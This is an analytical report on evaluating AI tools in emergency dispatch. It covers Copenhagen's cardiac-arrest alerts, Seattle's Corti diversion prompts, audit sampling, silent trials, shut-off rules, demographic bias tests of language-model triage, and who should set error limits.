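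Recognising an arrest does not usually save the patient, so a ratio of 28 may be harder to accept than it sounds. In the Dutch study mentioned earlier, three-month survival was nine percentage points higher when the dispatcher had recognised the arrest. If recognition caused the whole difference, the 54 extra recognitions would save about five people, with roughly 300 responses for each life saved. If it caused a third of the difference, there would be over 900 responses for each life saved.

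Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is a modest increase for a service with spare ambulances, but each of these responses also takes up a doctor's time.

The false discovery rate of 82% makes the alerts look more wasteful than they were. Almost two-thirds of the 4,283 false alerts were wrong about cardiac arrest but didn't cause a false alarm, because the patients got a full response anyway. Presumably they seemed critically ill for some other reason.

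### Why dispatchers ignore good advice

Dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests in the alert group. Judging by the group without alerts, they would have missed about 30 if they had received no alerts. The best estimate is therefore that alerts led dispatchers to recognize about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, although the true share could be zero.

Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the alerts. Across the trial, only about one in 29 alerts that would have changed the response was for a real cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who always trusted their own judgement over the software would usually have been right, and would rarely have learned about the times they were wrong. The number of alerts was probably not the main problem, since the whole centre received only about five a day.

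The alerts also gave dispatchers little reason to change their minds. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the Copenhagen software as its example of a tool that does not explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training.

A language model could give a reason for its advice, such as "the caller described snoring sounds after a collapse", which the dispatcher could check against what they had heard. But a model can also give a plausible reason for wrong advice, which could make that advice more persuasive. A centre would need to test whether explanations help dispatchers tell good advice from bad or just make them follow the advice more often.

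Alerts may work better if following them takes less work. The Copenhagen protocol required dispatchers who followed an alert to send two vehicles. An alert to recheck the patient's breathing would have taken a few seconds to follow. A one-in-29 chance of cardiac arrest easily justifies another question, even if a service would not send a doctor on those odds.

Later research has not settled how to get dispatchers to use good advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and the Swedish trial in which Spangler and colleagues gave dispatchers risk scores. The two trials showed no consistent improvement. Only two of the 18 studies used a large language model as the main system, and neither tested how dispatchers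 respond to its advice on live calls.

### When dispatchers trust the software too much

Dispatchers can over-rely on the model by following a wrong alert, or by ceasing to look for a problem because no alert has appeared. The published Copenhagen results do not measure either.

The trial collected the data needed to measure whether the alerts caused false alarms. Dispatchers saw 2,122 of the false alerts, and the software hid the other 2,161. If patients got a full response more often when dispatchers saw the alert, the alerts were causing false alarms. Blomberg and colleagues report only the combined figure for both groups. Because they left false alerts out of the main outcome, software whose alerts led dispatchers to treat every flagged call as a cardiac arrest would have looked like a complete success.

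Measuring whether dispatchers become less vigilant when no alert appears would take a different trial. In Copenhagen, all the dispatchers worked with the software, so no group knew they had to manage without it. A centre could switch the software off on randomly chosen days, tell the dispatchers, and compare how many emergencies they caught on their own on days with and without it.

The software was sometimes down, and dispatchers could not tell whether it was running unless an alert appeared. If they had relied on it completely, they would have recognised 85% of cardiac arrests while it was running but only about 64% overall, which is worse than the 77.5% they achieved by using their own judgement. An obvious warning that the software is down would take little effort to add and would remove much of this risk.

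### Seattle's prompts to send less help

Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has analysed every medical 911 call handled by Seattle's fire department. When it identifies a suitable caller, it suggests that the dispatcher transfer them to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the practice in June, after the department had used it for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review.

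The nurses work in Texas for American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor. They can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance. But an ambulance ordered by a nurse may take hours to arrive. In 2022 the department exempted these ambulances from its time standards and tracking, according to *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026). So a nurse who spots an emergency may be unable to undo the delay.

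If the software wrongly suggests the nurse line and the dispatcher agrees, an emergency is missed. A dispatcher who ignores that suggestion protects the patient, whereas ignoring a correct alert in Copenhagen left a cardiac arrest unrecognised. Because the software never advises sending more help, even perfect suggestions could not catch an emergency that the dispatcher was already going to send to the nurses. The software can help emergency patients only indirectly, by keeping ambulances free.

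In 2024, a Corti news release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, as crediting the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%, according to Beekman. Some of the rise could be due to growth in total calls, which would produce more diversions even without prompts. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reports that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, described a rapidly rising call load.

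The nurse line became busier, but the increase does not show whether the extra callers belonged there. Suppose dispatchers used to divert 1,000 callers a year, 10 of whom had emergencies, and now divert 1,320. If 3% of the extra 320 have emergencies, the number of missed emergencies roughly doubles, from 10 to 20, but the share of diverted callers with an emergency rises only from 1.0% to 1.5%. To judge the prompts, Seattle would have to look at the callers whom dispatchers diverted only because of a prompt.

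The department could not do this with the figures it had. In May 2026, it had no measures to share that showed whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. In September, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the programme but did not immediately give details. Scoggins also told the city council that it was up to the contractor to track waits for ambulances ordered by nurses. Without data on those waits and the patients' later diagnoses, evaluators could count how often dispatchers followed the prompts but not how often the prompts were wrong.

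Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others. At a 2025 symposium, he said they had not, but that the department had validated the system and should turn it on for more serious calls next. The published evidence does not support extending it, because nobody has shown that the extra callers could safely wait.

A technology officer in Seattle's government foresaw some of these problems in 2019, before the prompts began. She warned the fire department in a memo that AI could treat callers unequally, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently little was done about them. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), she also raised the risk of bias based on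 accents, disabilities and race in the memo. After the memo became public, experts called on the city to suspend the AI until a public evaluation was complete.

Bias is a serious risk when a prompt can only reduce the help a caller gets, though the memo does not show that Seattle's software is biased. If the software misunderstands callers with a certain accent and wrongly suggests the nurse line more often for them, those callers will have more missed emergencies unless dispatchers notice the errors. A citywide average error rate could hide this.

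The department replied that it has taken a conservative approach and that dispatchers have the final say. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti says trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that Corti's role is to support them, not to "replace or override clinical judgment".

Those safeguards matter, because a dispatcher who risked a reprimand for ignoring prompts would have a reason to follow bad ones. But the replies describe who is responsible for the decision and leave out how often it is wrong. The department and Corti also credit the prompts with a large rise in diversions. If the prompts caused that rise, they changed what happened to some callers, so the department and Corti cannot treat the prompts as irrelevant to any mistakes among those diversions.

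In 2022, a dispatcher transferred a 71-year-old woman to the nurse line, and she waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance. She called 911 back several times and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that the contractor settled in 2026. The live AI prompts cannot have influenced her call because they began in December 2023, although an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) says that the AI contributed to a wrongful death lawsuit. Her case shows how dangerous the nurse line could be for a wrongly diverted caller even before the software began sending more people to it.

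### Whether to limit the model, the pair or both

An error limit should always cover the software and dispatchers together, because their joint decision determines what help the patient gets. It should count every call, including those the software did not analyse. In Copenhagen, a limit based on the software's 85% sensitivity would have hidden that the software was sometimes down, that dispatchers ignored some alerts, and that together they recognised fewer cardiac arrests than the software did alone.

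The software also needs its own limit for advice to send less help. Suppose a service has 1,000 emergencies a year, and its dispatchers would divert 20 of them to a nurse line without prompting. The software wrongly suggests the nurse line for some of the other 980. The table shows the resulting miss rates.

| Emergencies with a wrong prompt | Dispatchers follow 40% of wrong prompts | Dispatchers follow all of them |
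|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 6% | 4.4% | 7.9% |

If the service only required dispatcher and software together to miss no more than 5% of emergencies, both versions of the software would pass as long as dispatchers stayed sceptical. But the second version would far exceed that limit if dispatchers began to trust it, perhaps after months of good advice or during a busy shift. The service should therefore test the software as if dispatchers followed every prompt, and require the miss rate to stay within the same limit.

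This rule may reject software whose mistakes dispatchers would have caught, and the service would then lose some safe diversions. That loss is reasonable when nobody knows how reliable the dispatchers' checks are. A service with good evidence that its dispatchers catch most wrong prompts could accept a somewhat higher error rate from the software.

Advice to send more help needs a different test. If dispatchers ignore all of it, the service misses as many emergencies as before, provided they haven't become less careful. The worst case for false alarms is that dispatchers follow every alert, which in Copenhagen would have meant sending 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. A service can decide in advance whether it could cope with that increase. It should also require dispatchers using the model to miss fewer emergencies than they did alone, since otherwise the alerts add work without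 helping anyone.

A language model that suggests a priority for each call can lead dispatchers to send more help or less than they otherwise would. The service should count the emergencies dispatchers catch because of the advice separately from those they miss because of it, since an overall figure can hide the harm. If the advice leads dispatchers to catch 30 emergencies they would have missed and to miss 20 they would have caught, the service misses 10 fewer overall. But those 20 patients are worse off because of the software, and the service might be able to protect them by showing dispatchers only the suggestions to send more help.

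To tell whether dispatchers are a useful check on the software, a service has to compare how often they follow correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice, because the miss rate of dispatcher and software together does not show this. If dispatchers follow 90% of the correct prompts and 10% of the wrong ones, they are catching most of the software's mistakes. If they follow 40% of both, they are not telling good advice from bad, and the service could get the same result by hiding 60% of the prompts at random and obeying the rest.

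## Auditing for missed emergencies and for unequal errors

An emergency service can count its false alarms from its ordinary records, since ambulance crews find out when a patient's problem is minor. It has to search for missed emergencies, because a caller who got advice or a place in the queue may never contact the service again.

The invented centre with two settings shows how hard that search is. Under setting B, it gives 89,150 of its 100,000 yearly calls a lower-priority response, and 50 of those, or about one in 1,800, are emergencies. If auditors chose 1,000 of these calls at random and found out what happened to each patient, they would find about half a missed emergency on average, and 57% of such audits would find none.

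Even if an audit finds no missed emergencies, the true share of emergencies among the lower-priority calls could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 267 missed emergencies a year and a miss rate of 22%. The same audit would also find no misses about one time in five under setting A, which misses three times as many emergencies as B.

### Why the calls that someone checked are misleading

A service will usually overestimate its sensitivity if it counts only patients whose outcome it knows, because it knows the outcome for nearly everyone who got an ambulance and for few of the others. Statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with a cancer scan in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008). Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy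 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five.

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 with normal scans represent 400 such patients, so their five cancers represent about 50. Scaling up both groups gives 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, a sensitivity of 57%.

The correction weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, compare several versions of it, all of which assume that this chance depends only on something the auditors have recorded, such as the test result. A call centre breaks this assumption if supervisors check recordings after a complaint, because those calls are more likely to contain a mistake. Auditors should therefore select calls at random, with known probabilities,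 and analyse complaints separately.

Weighting removes the bias, but chance still affects the estimate. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. At the invented centre, each miss in a random audit of 1,000 calls represents 89 misses. The estimated sensitivity is 100% if the auditors find no misses, 91% if they find one and 84% if they find two, so this audit cannot produce the true figure of 95%.

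### Checking more of the doubtful calls

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on calls that the software nearly flagged. Suppose 9,150 of the lower-priority calls scored just below the threshold and include 40 of the 50 misses. The other 80,000 scored very low and include the remaining ten. Suppose also that the auditors can follow up 4,000 calls in total.

| Borderline calls checked | Low-scoring calls checked | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total (true total: 50) |
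|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 3,589 (purely random choice) | 2.2 | 33 |
| 1,600 | 2,400 | 7.3 | 23 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 13.2 | 30 |

With the second plan, each miss found among the borderline calls counts as about six in the estimated total, and each miss found among the low-scoring calls counts as 33. The third plan finds the most misses, which helps a centre learn why they happen. But each miss found among its 1,000 low-scoring calls would count as 80, so its estimate of the total is almost as uncertain as the one from random sampling.

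Auditors should never skip low-scoring calls, because software can be confident and wrong. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots were confident every time they missed an emergency.

Even the second plan has a wide margin of error. Its estimate of the miss rate would be about 3% if it were one standard error too low and about 7% if it were one standard error too high, so it could fall on either side of a 5% limit.

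### Linking calls to hospital and death records

Matching calls to existing records can cover far more patients than auditors could check. Denmark is well suited to this because every resident has an identification number that appears in both call records and national registers. Even there, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* could use only 191,524 of 314,134 calls (61%) because the rest lacked a valid identification number or a dispatch code. The missing calls may well be riskier than average, since a call-taker is less likely to get an identification number from someone who is confused or is calling about a stranger.

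Records also leave out some groups of people. *Which symptoms pose the highest risk in patients calling for an ambulance?*, a study from North Denmark, had dates of death only for the region's residents, so its mortality figures exclude visitors. A centre should report how many calls it failed to match to records, and follow up a random sample of those calls by phone.

A match shows that something went wrong for the patient, but reviewers usually have to listen to the call to learn whether the service made a mistake. In one Danish case, a son said twice that his mother had severe difficulty breathing. The call-taker sent a less urgent ambulance for a possible broken arm, and the crew found her in cardiac arrest. The response would have looked reasonable to anyone who read only the dispatch code. In 13 of the 18 deaths that the reviewers judged potentially preventable, the call-taker had not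 used the protocol or had used it incorrectly.

Auditors who search only by deaths have to read many records to find few missed emergencies. *Characteristics of low acuity prehospital emergency patients with 48-h mortality* covers 435 Copenhagen patients, but only 147 of their ambulances followed a call to the emergency number. Family doctors, hospitals or the police requested most of the others.

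A centre can find more missed emergencies by checking hospital diagnoses, provided it searches for the right diagnoses. A list of the best-known emergencies would leave out perforated and bleeding stomach ulcers. *Prehospital triage of patients diagnosed with perforated peptic ulcer* found that patients with these ulcers got the highest priority less often than patients with five better-known emergencies, yet their 30-day mortality was similar to that of patients with trauma or heart-related chest pain.

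### Callers who ring back

Hospital and death records can take weeks to arrive, whereas a second call may come within the hour. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, used second calls to find possible misses on Copenhagen's medical helpline. They looked for callers who met three conditions:

1. The helpline had not offered them a home visit, an emergency department appointment or a hospital admission.
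2. They called the emergency number for an ambulance within two hours.
3. The ambulance took them to hospital, which admitted them.

Of 937,056 calls in 2014, 939 met the conditions. The researchers excluded 612 of these, including calls about psychiatric problems and calls unrelated to the original complaint, which left 327. They report this as 0.04% of all calls. But only about 40% of callers had been told to look after themselves or see their family doctor, and the 327 are about 0.09% of that group.

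The true number of misses must be higher, because the rule leaves out people who waited three hours before ringing back, took a taxi to hospital or died at home. It also counts some patients who were not seriously ill at the first call but got worse afterwards.

Repeat calls are a poor measure of the miss rate but a good early warning. If a centre hands its non-emergency line to an AI agent and the number of callers who then ring 911 within two hours doubles, the centre should start listening to those calls the same day.

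### How many emergencies a test needs

However the centre finds emergencies to audit, it needs enough of them to limit how high the miss rate could plausibly be. If a system misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of catching n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate when the system has caught all n. For large n, this limit is close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

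For a 5% limit, the shortcut requires 60 emergencies without a miss, and the exact formula requires 59, the same as the Neyman–Pearson method. These must be emergencies that the centre would have found whether or not the software flagged them. If the centre collected them only from calls the software marked urgent, the software would pass no matter how many other emergencies it missed.

*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four real-world studies of rule-based triage tools. One study reported 100% sensitivity for emergencies but included only ten of them, so the tool could still miss up to 26% of emergencies in the long run.

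Good software is also likely to fail a test with the minimum of 59, because the test allows no misses. The next table lists larger tests with the same 95% confidence.

| Emergencies in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a system with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 208 | 5 | 76% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% |

A centre has to choose the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 59, extends the test to 93 after one miss, and keeps extending it after each further miss, it gives unsafe software several chances to pass.

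### Running the software silently before launch

A centre can collect these emergencies without putting patients at risk by running the software on live calls while staff sort them as usual. The software records the priority it would have assigned, and nobody acts on it. The Copenhagen trial similarly hid half of the alerts from dispatchers.

Silent running means that comparing software with staff takes much less work, because the centre has to follow up only the calls on which the two disagree. Suppose over a year the software flags 140 emergencies that staff missed, and staff catch 40 that the software would have missed. The software would have missed 100 fewer emergencies than the staff did. Emergencies that both missed don't affect the difference, since they add equally to both totals.

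Emergencies that both the software and staff miss affect whether the software meets a fixed limit. If the software missed only the 40 emergencies that staff caught, its miss rate among 1,000 emergencies would be 4%, but another 20 that both missed would raise the rate to 6%. To check a fixed limit, the centre therefore also needs a random sample of the calls to which both gave a lower response. It can't safely assume that few of these calls are emergencies, because a vague or misleading description may cause both to miss one.

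When the silent software flags a call that staff have given a low priority, somebody should ring the patient back promptly. The centre also learns more about the outcome by ringing back, and this doesn't bias the comparison between software and staff if both have already recorded their decisions.

The invented centre would need about four months to collect 336 emergencies. A shorter trial could also miss a whole season, such as winter, when breathing problems are more common.

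Silent running cannot test whether an AI agent that talks to callers would ask the right questions, because the agent only receives answers to the call-taker's questions. Before such an agent works alone, a centre could let it take calls while a member of staff listens to each one and can take over at once. Neither trial shows what dispatchers will do when they see the AI's advice.

### Testing again after every change

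Test results apply only to the software version the centre tested. Suppliers replace models, engineers edit prompts, and speech recognition gets updates. Any of these changes can affect which emergencies the system misses.

Young and Matthews (2026) show in *EQUITRIAGE* how much a prompt can matter. They tested five language models on cases from a Boston emergency department, using a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. When they told Gemini 3 Flash to reason through each case step by step, it put 93% of the patients in level 1. Its agreement with the hospital's triage staff, measured by weighted kappa, fell from 0.60 to 0.01, close to chance. In the German study of 16 models, a step-by-step prompt had produced the best agreement with nurses, so a centre cannot tell from a prompt's wording whether a change will help.

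The centre should keep a fixed set of recorded calls with known outcomes, including at least a few hundred emergencies, and run every new version on it. It should compare the old and new versions call by call. If each misses ten emergencies but only two are the same, the totals are equal even though the update would harm eight patients and help eight others.

The centre needs to know how often the same version gives different answers to the same case before it blames an update for a change. Young and Matthews ran 499 cases through Gemini 3 Flash twice and got different answers for two of them. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran ten models five times each on 352 children's cases. Seven models never changed an answer, but one gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of the cases.

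If engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the system does well on a fixed set of calls, the score stops predicting how it will do on new ones. The centre should keep some of the calls hidden from the supplier and add recent ones regularly.

Error rates can also drift when the software stays the same, because callers and illnesses change. A new virus may produce symptoms that used to be harmless, or a new phone menu may send more urgent callers to the non-emergency line. Since outcomes arrive late, the centre also needs a daily measure that does not depend on them, such as the share of calls the software flags.

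Under setting B, that share is normally 10.9%, or about 208 of the 1,900 calls in a week. A fall to 8%, or about 153 calls, would be far outside the usual variation. That would be a reason to check calls, but it wouldn't prove that the software is missing more emergencies, since it might just have been a quiet week. A stable share doesn't prove the software is safe either, because it could be flagging the wrong callers.

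### When to switch the system off

A centre should write its shut-off rule before launch, when nobody has a record to defend. If the rule is to suspend the system once the whole 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is above a 5% limit, the centre would need to find 11 misses among 100 emergencies before suspending it.

This rule is slow because the invented centre needs about five weeks to collect 100 emergencies, plus the time it takes for outcomes to arrive. Even if the true miss rate had doubled to 10%, the centre would have only a 42% chance of finding at least 11 misses in those 100. Checking every month would raise the chance of eventually catching the problem, but would also give a safe system more chances to fail through bad luck. The centre therefore has to allow for the number of checks when it sets the trigger.

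Some faults justify switching the system off even without statistical evidence, such as a supplier changing the model without notice, or the software giving a low priority to a caller who clearly said that the patient was not breathing. One such call shows that a basic safeguard has failed, even though it does not show that the miss rate has risen.

Switching off the software protects patients only if whatever replaces it is safer. Suppose the software's miss rate has risen from 5% to 10%, but the staff who would take over miss 15%. Returning all calls to staff would then increase missed emergencies. Going back to the previous version or lowering the decision threshold would be better, provided the centre has tested that option. The centre can take the staff's miss rate from the silent trial, although staff who have not sorted calls for a year may have become less accurate.

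The centre also needs enough people to take the calls when the AI agent is switched off. If the agent normally answers hundreds of calls a day and the centre has cut the staff who used to answer them, urgent callers could be left in a long queue. Practising the switch-off on a normal day would reveal that problem before a real fault occurs.

### When an average hides a group

An overall miss rate can hide differences between groups of callers, as well as extra misses during ambulance shortages. If callers who speak the local language poorly account for a tenth of emergencies, a system that misses 14% of theirs and 4% of the rest has an overall miss rate of 5%.

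*Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022) documents a gap of this kind among heart attack patients in Copenhagen. The study linked hospital diagnoses to 5,418 calls to the emergency number and the medical helpline. Of these calls, 78% led to an emergency ambulance, but the share was 90% when the call-taker had recorded chest pain as the main symptom and 40% when they had recorded something else. Patients without recorded chest pain were older (median age 73.5, compared with 67.5) and more often women (44%, compared with 31%). A service that treats chest pain as the main sign of a heart attack will therefore miss more heart attacks in older people and women, even if it doesn't use age or sex.

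Those misses may have caused fewer deaths than the gap suggests. Møller and colleagues estimated that sending an emergency ambulance to every patient without chest pain would not have improved survival. Giving aspirin to all those who did get an emergency ambulance might have cut their 30-day mortality from 12.8% to 7.4%. That estimate comes from comparing patient records, so it may overstate the benefit if sicker patients were less likely to get aspirin.

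**Unusual descriptions.** Gamst-Jensen and colleagues listened to 31 helpline calls about 19 of the patients who later went to hospital by ambulance. Many callers had not described their illness in textbook terms. One older woman compared her severe abdominal pain to kidney stones, and her breathing was audibly affected. The call-handler suggested paracetamol and rest for what was "probably just a stomach infection". When she later called for an ambulance, the service recorded her problem as chest pain. A middle-aged man with gallstones suggested he might be constipated or have eaten too much.

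In both cases, an early harmless explanation seems to have ended the search for a dangerous one. Of the 31 calls, 21 met the study's standard for good communication, so poor communication was not the only cause. But the researchers did not listen to correctly sorted calls for comparison, so they could not measure how much an unusual description raises the risk of a miss.

### Changing one detail about the person

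Researchers can test a model for unequal treatment without waiting for outcomes by giving it the same case twice and changing only one personal detail. This isolates the effect of that detail, which comparing real calls cannot do because callers from different groups also differ in their illnesses.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, applied this method to police calls. They wrote 15 pairs of call transcripts in English and Mandarin and had 11 language models assign each call one of five priority levels. The transcripts in each pair differed in whether someone wore Islamic dress or had a Muslim name, was a woman or a man, or was described as Black.

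In the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the detail shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 of a level. In the nine ambiguous scenarios, such as someone loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207. A test made up mostly of clear emergencies would therefore have made the models look fair.

The overall average also hid differences between the languages. The table gives the average shift in priority levels, ignoring its direction.

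| Detail changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or Muslim name | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Woman or man | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Suspect described as Black | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The direction varied by scenario rather than following a simple stereotype. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the average priority when he left a bag at a subway station, but lowered it when he loitered near a monument. When a caller reported being followed home by a man, describing him as Black lowered the average priority by 0.22 levels in English, which could make the caller wait longer for help.

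Guey and colleagues did not decide which priority was correct, so their results show unequal treatment but not which version of a call the models got wrong. False alarms are also more serious in police calls, because an unnecessary urgent response can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing. The study collected 19,800 answers, but they come from only 15 scenarios. Each model was given each transcript 30 times, with only the caller's opening and closing phrases changed.

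**Men and women in the emergency department.** *EQUITRIAGE* has far more cases. Young and Matthews took 9,346 patients from hospital records and made a second version of each with the opposite gender and a new first name. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions got different urgency levels. Combined with the published ratio of flips against women to flips against men, it shows how often women and men each got the less urgent level.

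| Model | Flip rate | Less urgent as a woman | Less urgent as a man | Flip rate without name, age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The last column suggests that a high flip rate does not always indicate gender bias. Without the name, age and gender, the two versions of a case should be practically identical, yet Nemotron still gave different answers in 63.5% of pairs. It seems inconsistent for everyone, which is dangerous for a different reason. Young and Matthews measured this inconsistency directly only for Gemini.

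The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man, and the imbalance disappeared when the identifying details were removed. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 of its flips and the man in ten. Gemini's imbalance was smaller and concentrated among older patients. Among those aged 65 or over, there were 2.1 flips against women for every one against men, while among those under 45 the numbers were nearly equal.

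A check based on hospital outcomes would not have revealed DeepSeek's bias, because within each urgency level the shares of women and men later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A centre therefore needs both kinds of test.

Differences can be larger for combinations of characteristics than for any one characteristic. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested older models and found that sex differences were most pronounced in certain racial groups.

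Telling a model to ignore such details doesn't reliably work. Aljohani and colleagues gave that instruction in their prompt, but adding that a family needed an interpreter still changed 26% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model. Most of those changes were towards more urgent care. Adding that the family spoke English changed 19%, mostly towards less urgent care. Further training on triage cases reduced both figures to about 6%.

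That improvement would be worthless if the model had learned to ignore everything added to a case, so Aljohani and colleagues tested it by adding real danger signs. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model chose a more urgent level in every case.

Tests that change one detail still leave out much of what happens on a real call. They keep the description of the symptoms the same, but people describe the same illness differently, which is one source of unequal errors. Written tests also leave out accents, which the Seattle memo identified as a risk. Only real outcomes, broken down by group, can show the combined effect of these differences. Alamoudi and colleagues found that none of the four studies they reviewed had compared triage accuracy between groups.

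### Which error to make equal

If emergencies are more common in one group than another, a service generally cannot make all the error rates equal. Even if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the group with more emergencies will have a higher false omission rate. To reduce that rate, the service would have to use a lower threshold for this group, which would give the group a lower miss rate and more false alarms.

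The miss rate is the better measure to compare across groups when the aim is to give people with emergencies an equal chance of an urgent response. The service should also compare false-alarm rates, since a group's miss rate can be low only because the system flags nearly all of that group's calls.

### Groups too small to certify

Suppose 2% of the invented centre's callers need an interpreter and have emergencies as often as everyone else. That gives 20 emergencies a year, so even the smallest test for a 5% limit, which allows no misses, would take three years. The test with 336 emergencies would take about 17 years, and the centre would have replaced the model many times by then. If the system catches all 20 emergencies in one year, its true miss rate in this group could still be 14%. Testing narrower groups, such as older women who need an interpreter, would take even longer.

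The centre should publish that range and not describe the system as safe for the group, because readers can easily mistake "no misses in 20 emergencies" for proof that there is no problem.

Centres that use the same version of the software can pool their results. Seventeen centres of this size could record 336 emergencies in one year among callers with interpreters. Auditors could miss a centre with poor interpreters or bad phone lines if they looked only at the combined figure, but they would still be able to detect a weakness in the software that affects every centre.

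Statisticians can also estimate the rates for all groups together, using data from larger groups to help estimate the rate for a small one. This gives steadier estimates but pulls the small group's rate towards the average. If the group is treated worse, the method will understate the gap until there is enough data to show it.

In the meantime, a centre can have interpreters and speakers with different accents re-record a few hundred past emergency calls, then check whether the software still catches the emergencies. This can expose translation and speech-recognition errors within weeks, but it cannot show how often real callers in the group would describe their symptoms differently from the original callers.

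Until the evidence is good enough, the centre can send these callers straight to a person. At the invented centre, that would be 2,000 calls a year, or five or six a day. This protects the callers only if staff miss fewer of their emergencies than the software does. Twenty emergencies a year are also too few to establish that quickly, so the pooled results should include the staff's misses as well as the software's.

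## Who sets the limits and what a written specification contains

An audit can compare a system with its error limits only if somebody has set them. Several parties could do so, but in Seattle each had only part of the information. The supplier knew how its prompts worked, the fire department's medical director wanted to use them on more serious calls, and the ambulance contractor was responsible for tracking how long diverted callers waited.

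| Who could decide | What they know best | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | how the model behaves in general, and when a new version is coming | the model itself, if its contract allows this use |
| Software supplier | the prompts, the possible thresholds and the results at other centres | the accuracy it declares to buyers |
| Medical director | what a delay does to patients, and how local crews work | the clinical safety of the dispatch rules |
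| Elected authority | how much money there is, and what residents will accept | the number of crews and call-takers |
| Regulator | how centres compare with one another | the minimum that every centre must meet |

The supplier should not choose the cost ratio, because it neither pays for the extra ambulances nor looks after the patients. It may also have its own reasons to want a low threshold, such as fear of lawsuits, or a high one, such as having advertised a 40% cut in workload. But a centre that buys software without stating a ratio leaves the choice to the supplier anyway, or accepts the model's default.

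The medical director is well placed to decide which conditions count as emergencies and how many of each the service may miss. Quebec's expert committee already makes similar decisions when it sets the urgency of each dispatch code. But a stricter limit on misses means more false alarms, and a medical director usually cannot hire the crews to respond to them. An elected council or a health ministry has to fund those responses, so it should approve the limit together with the budget.

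Elected officials have a strong reason to avoid that vote, because after a death opponents could quote it as proof that the council had agreed to let people die. It may help to show the council two workable options alongside the number of emergencies staff miss now. For the invented centre in the earlier sections, the options were 150 missed emergencies a year with 2,970 false alarms, or 50 with 9,900.

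### Local limits or a common minimum

Centres have good reasons to set different limits, because they differ in how many of their callers have emergencies and in capacity. At the invented centre, catching one more emergency meant about 69 more false alarms when 1% of callers had an emergency, but only about six more when 10% did. A city with idle crews can absorb false alarms that would tie up a rural district's only ambulance.

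The first argument for a common minimum is equal treatment. Two people with the same symptoms should not face very different risks of having an emergency missed because they live on opposite sides of a county line.

A common minimum also makes it harder for a service to hide a shortage of crews by raising its threshold for urgent calls. Suppose a service reaches 7,500 of its 10,000 urgent callers on time. It then raises its threshold so that 2,000 of those callers no longer count as urgent, and reaches 7,000 of the remaining 8,000 on time. Its published score rises from 75% to 87.5% with no new crews, even if some of the 2,000 were having a stroke.

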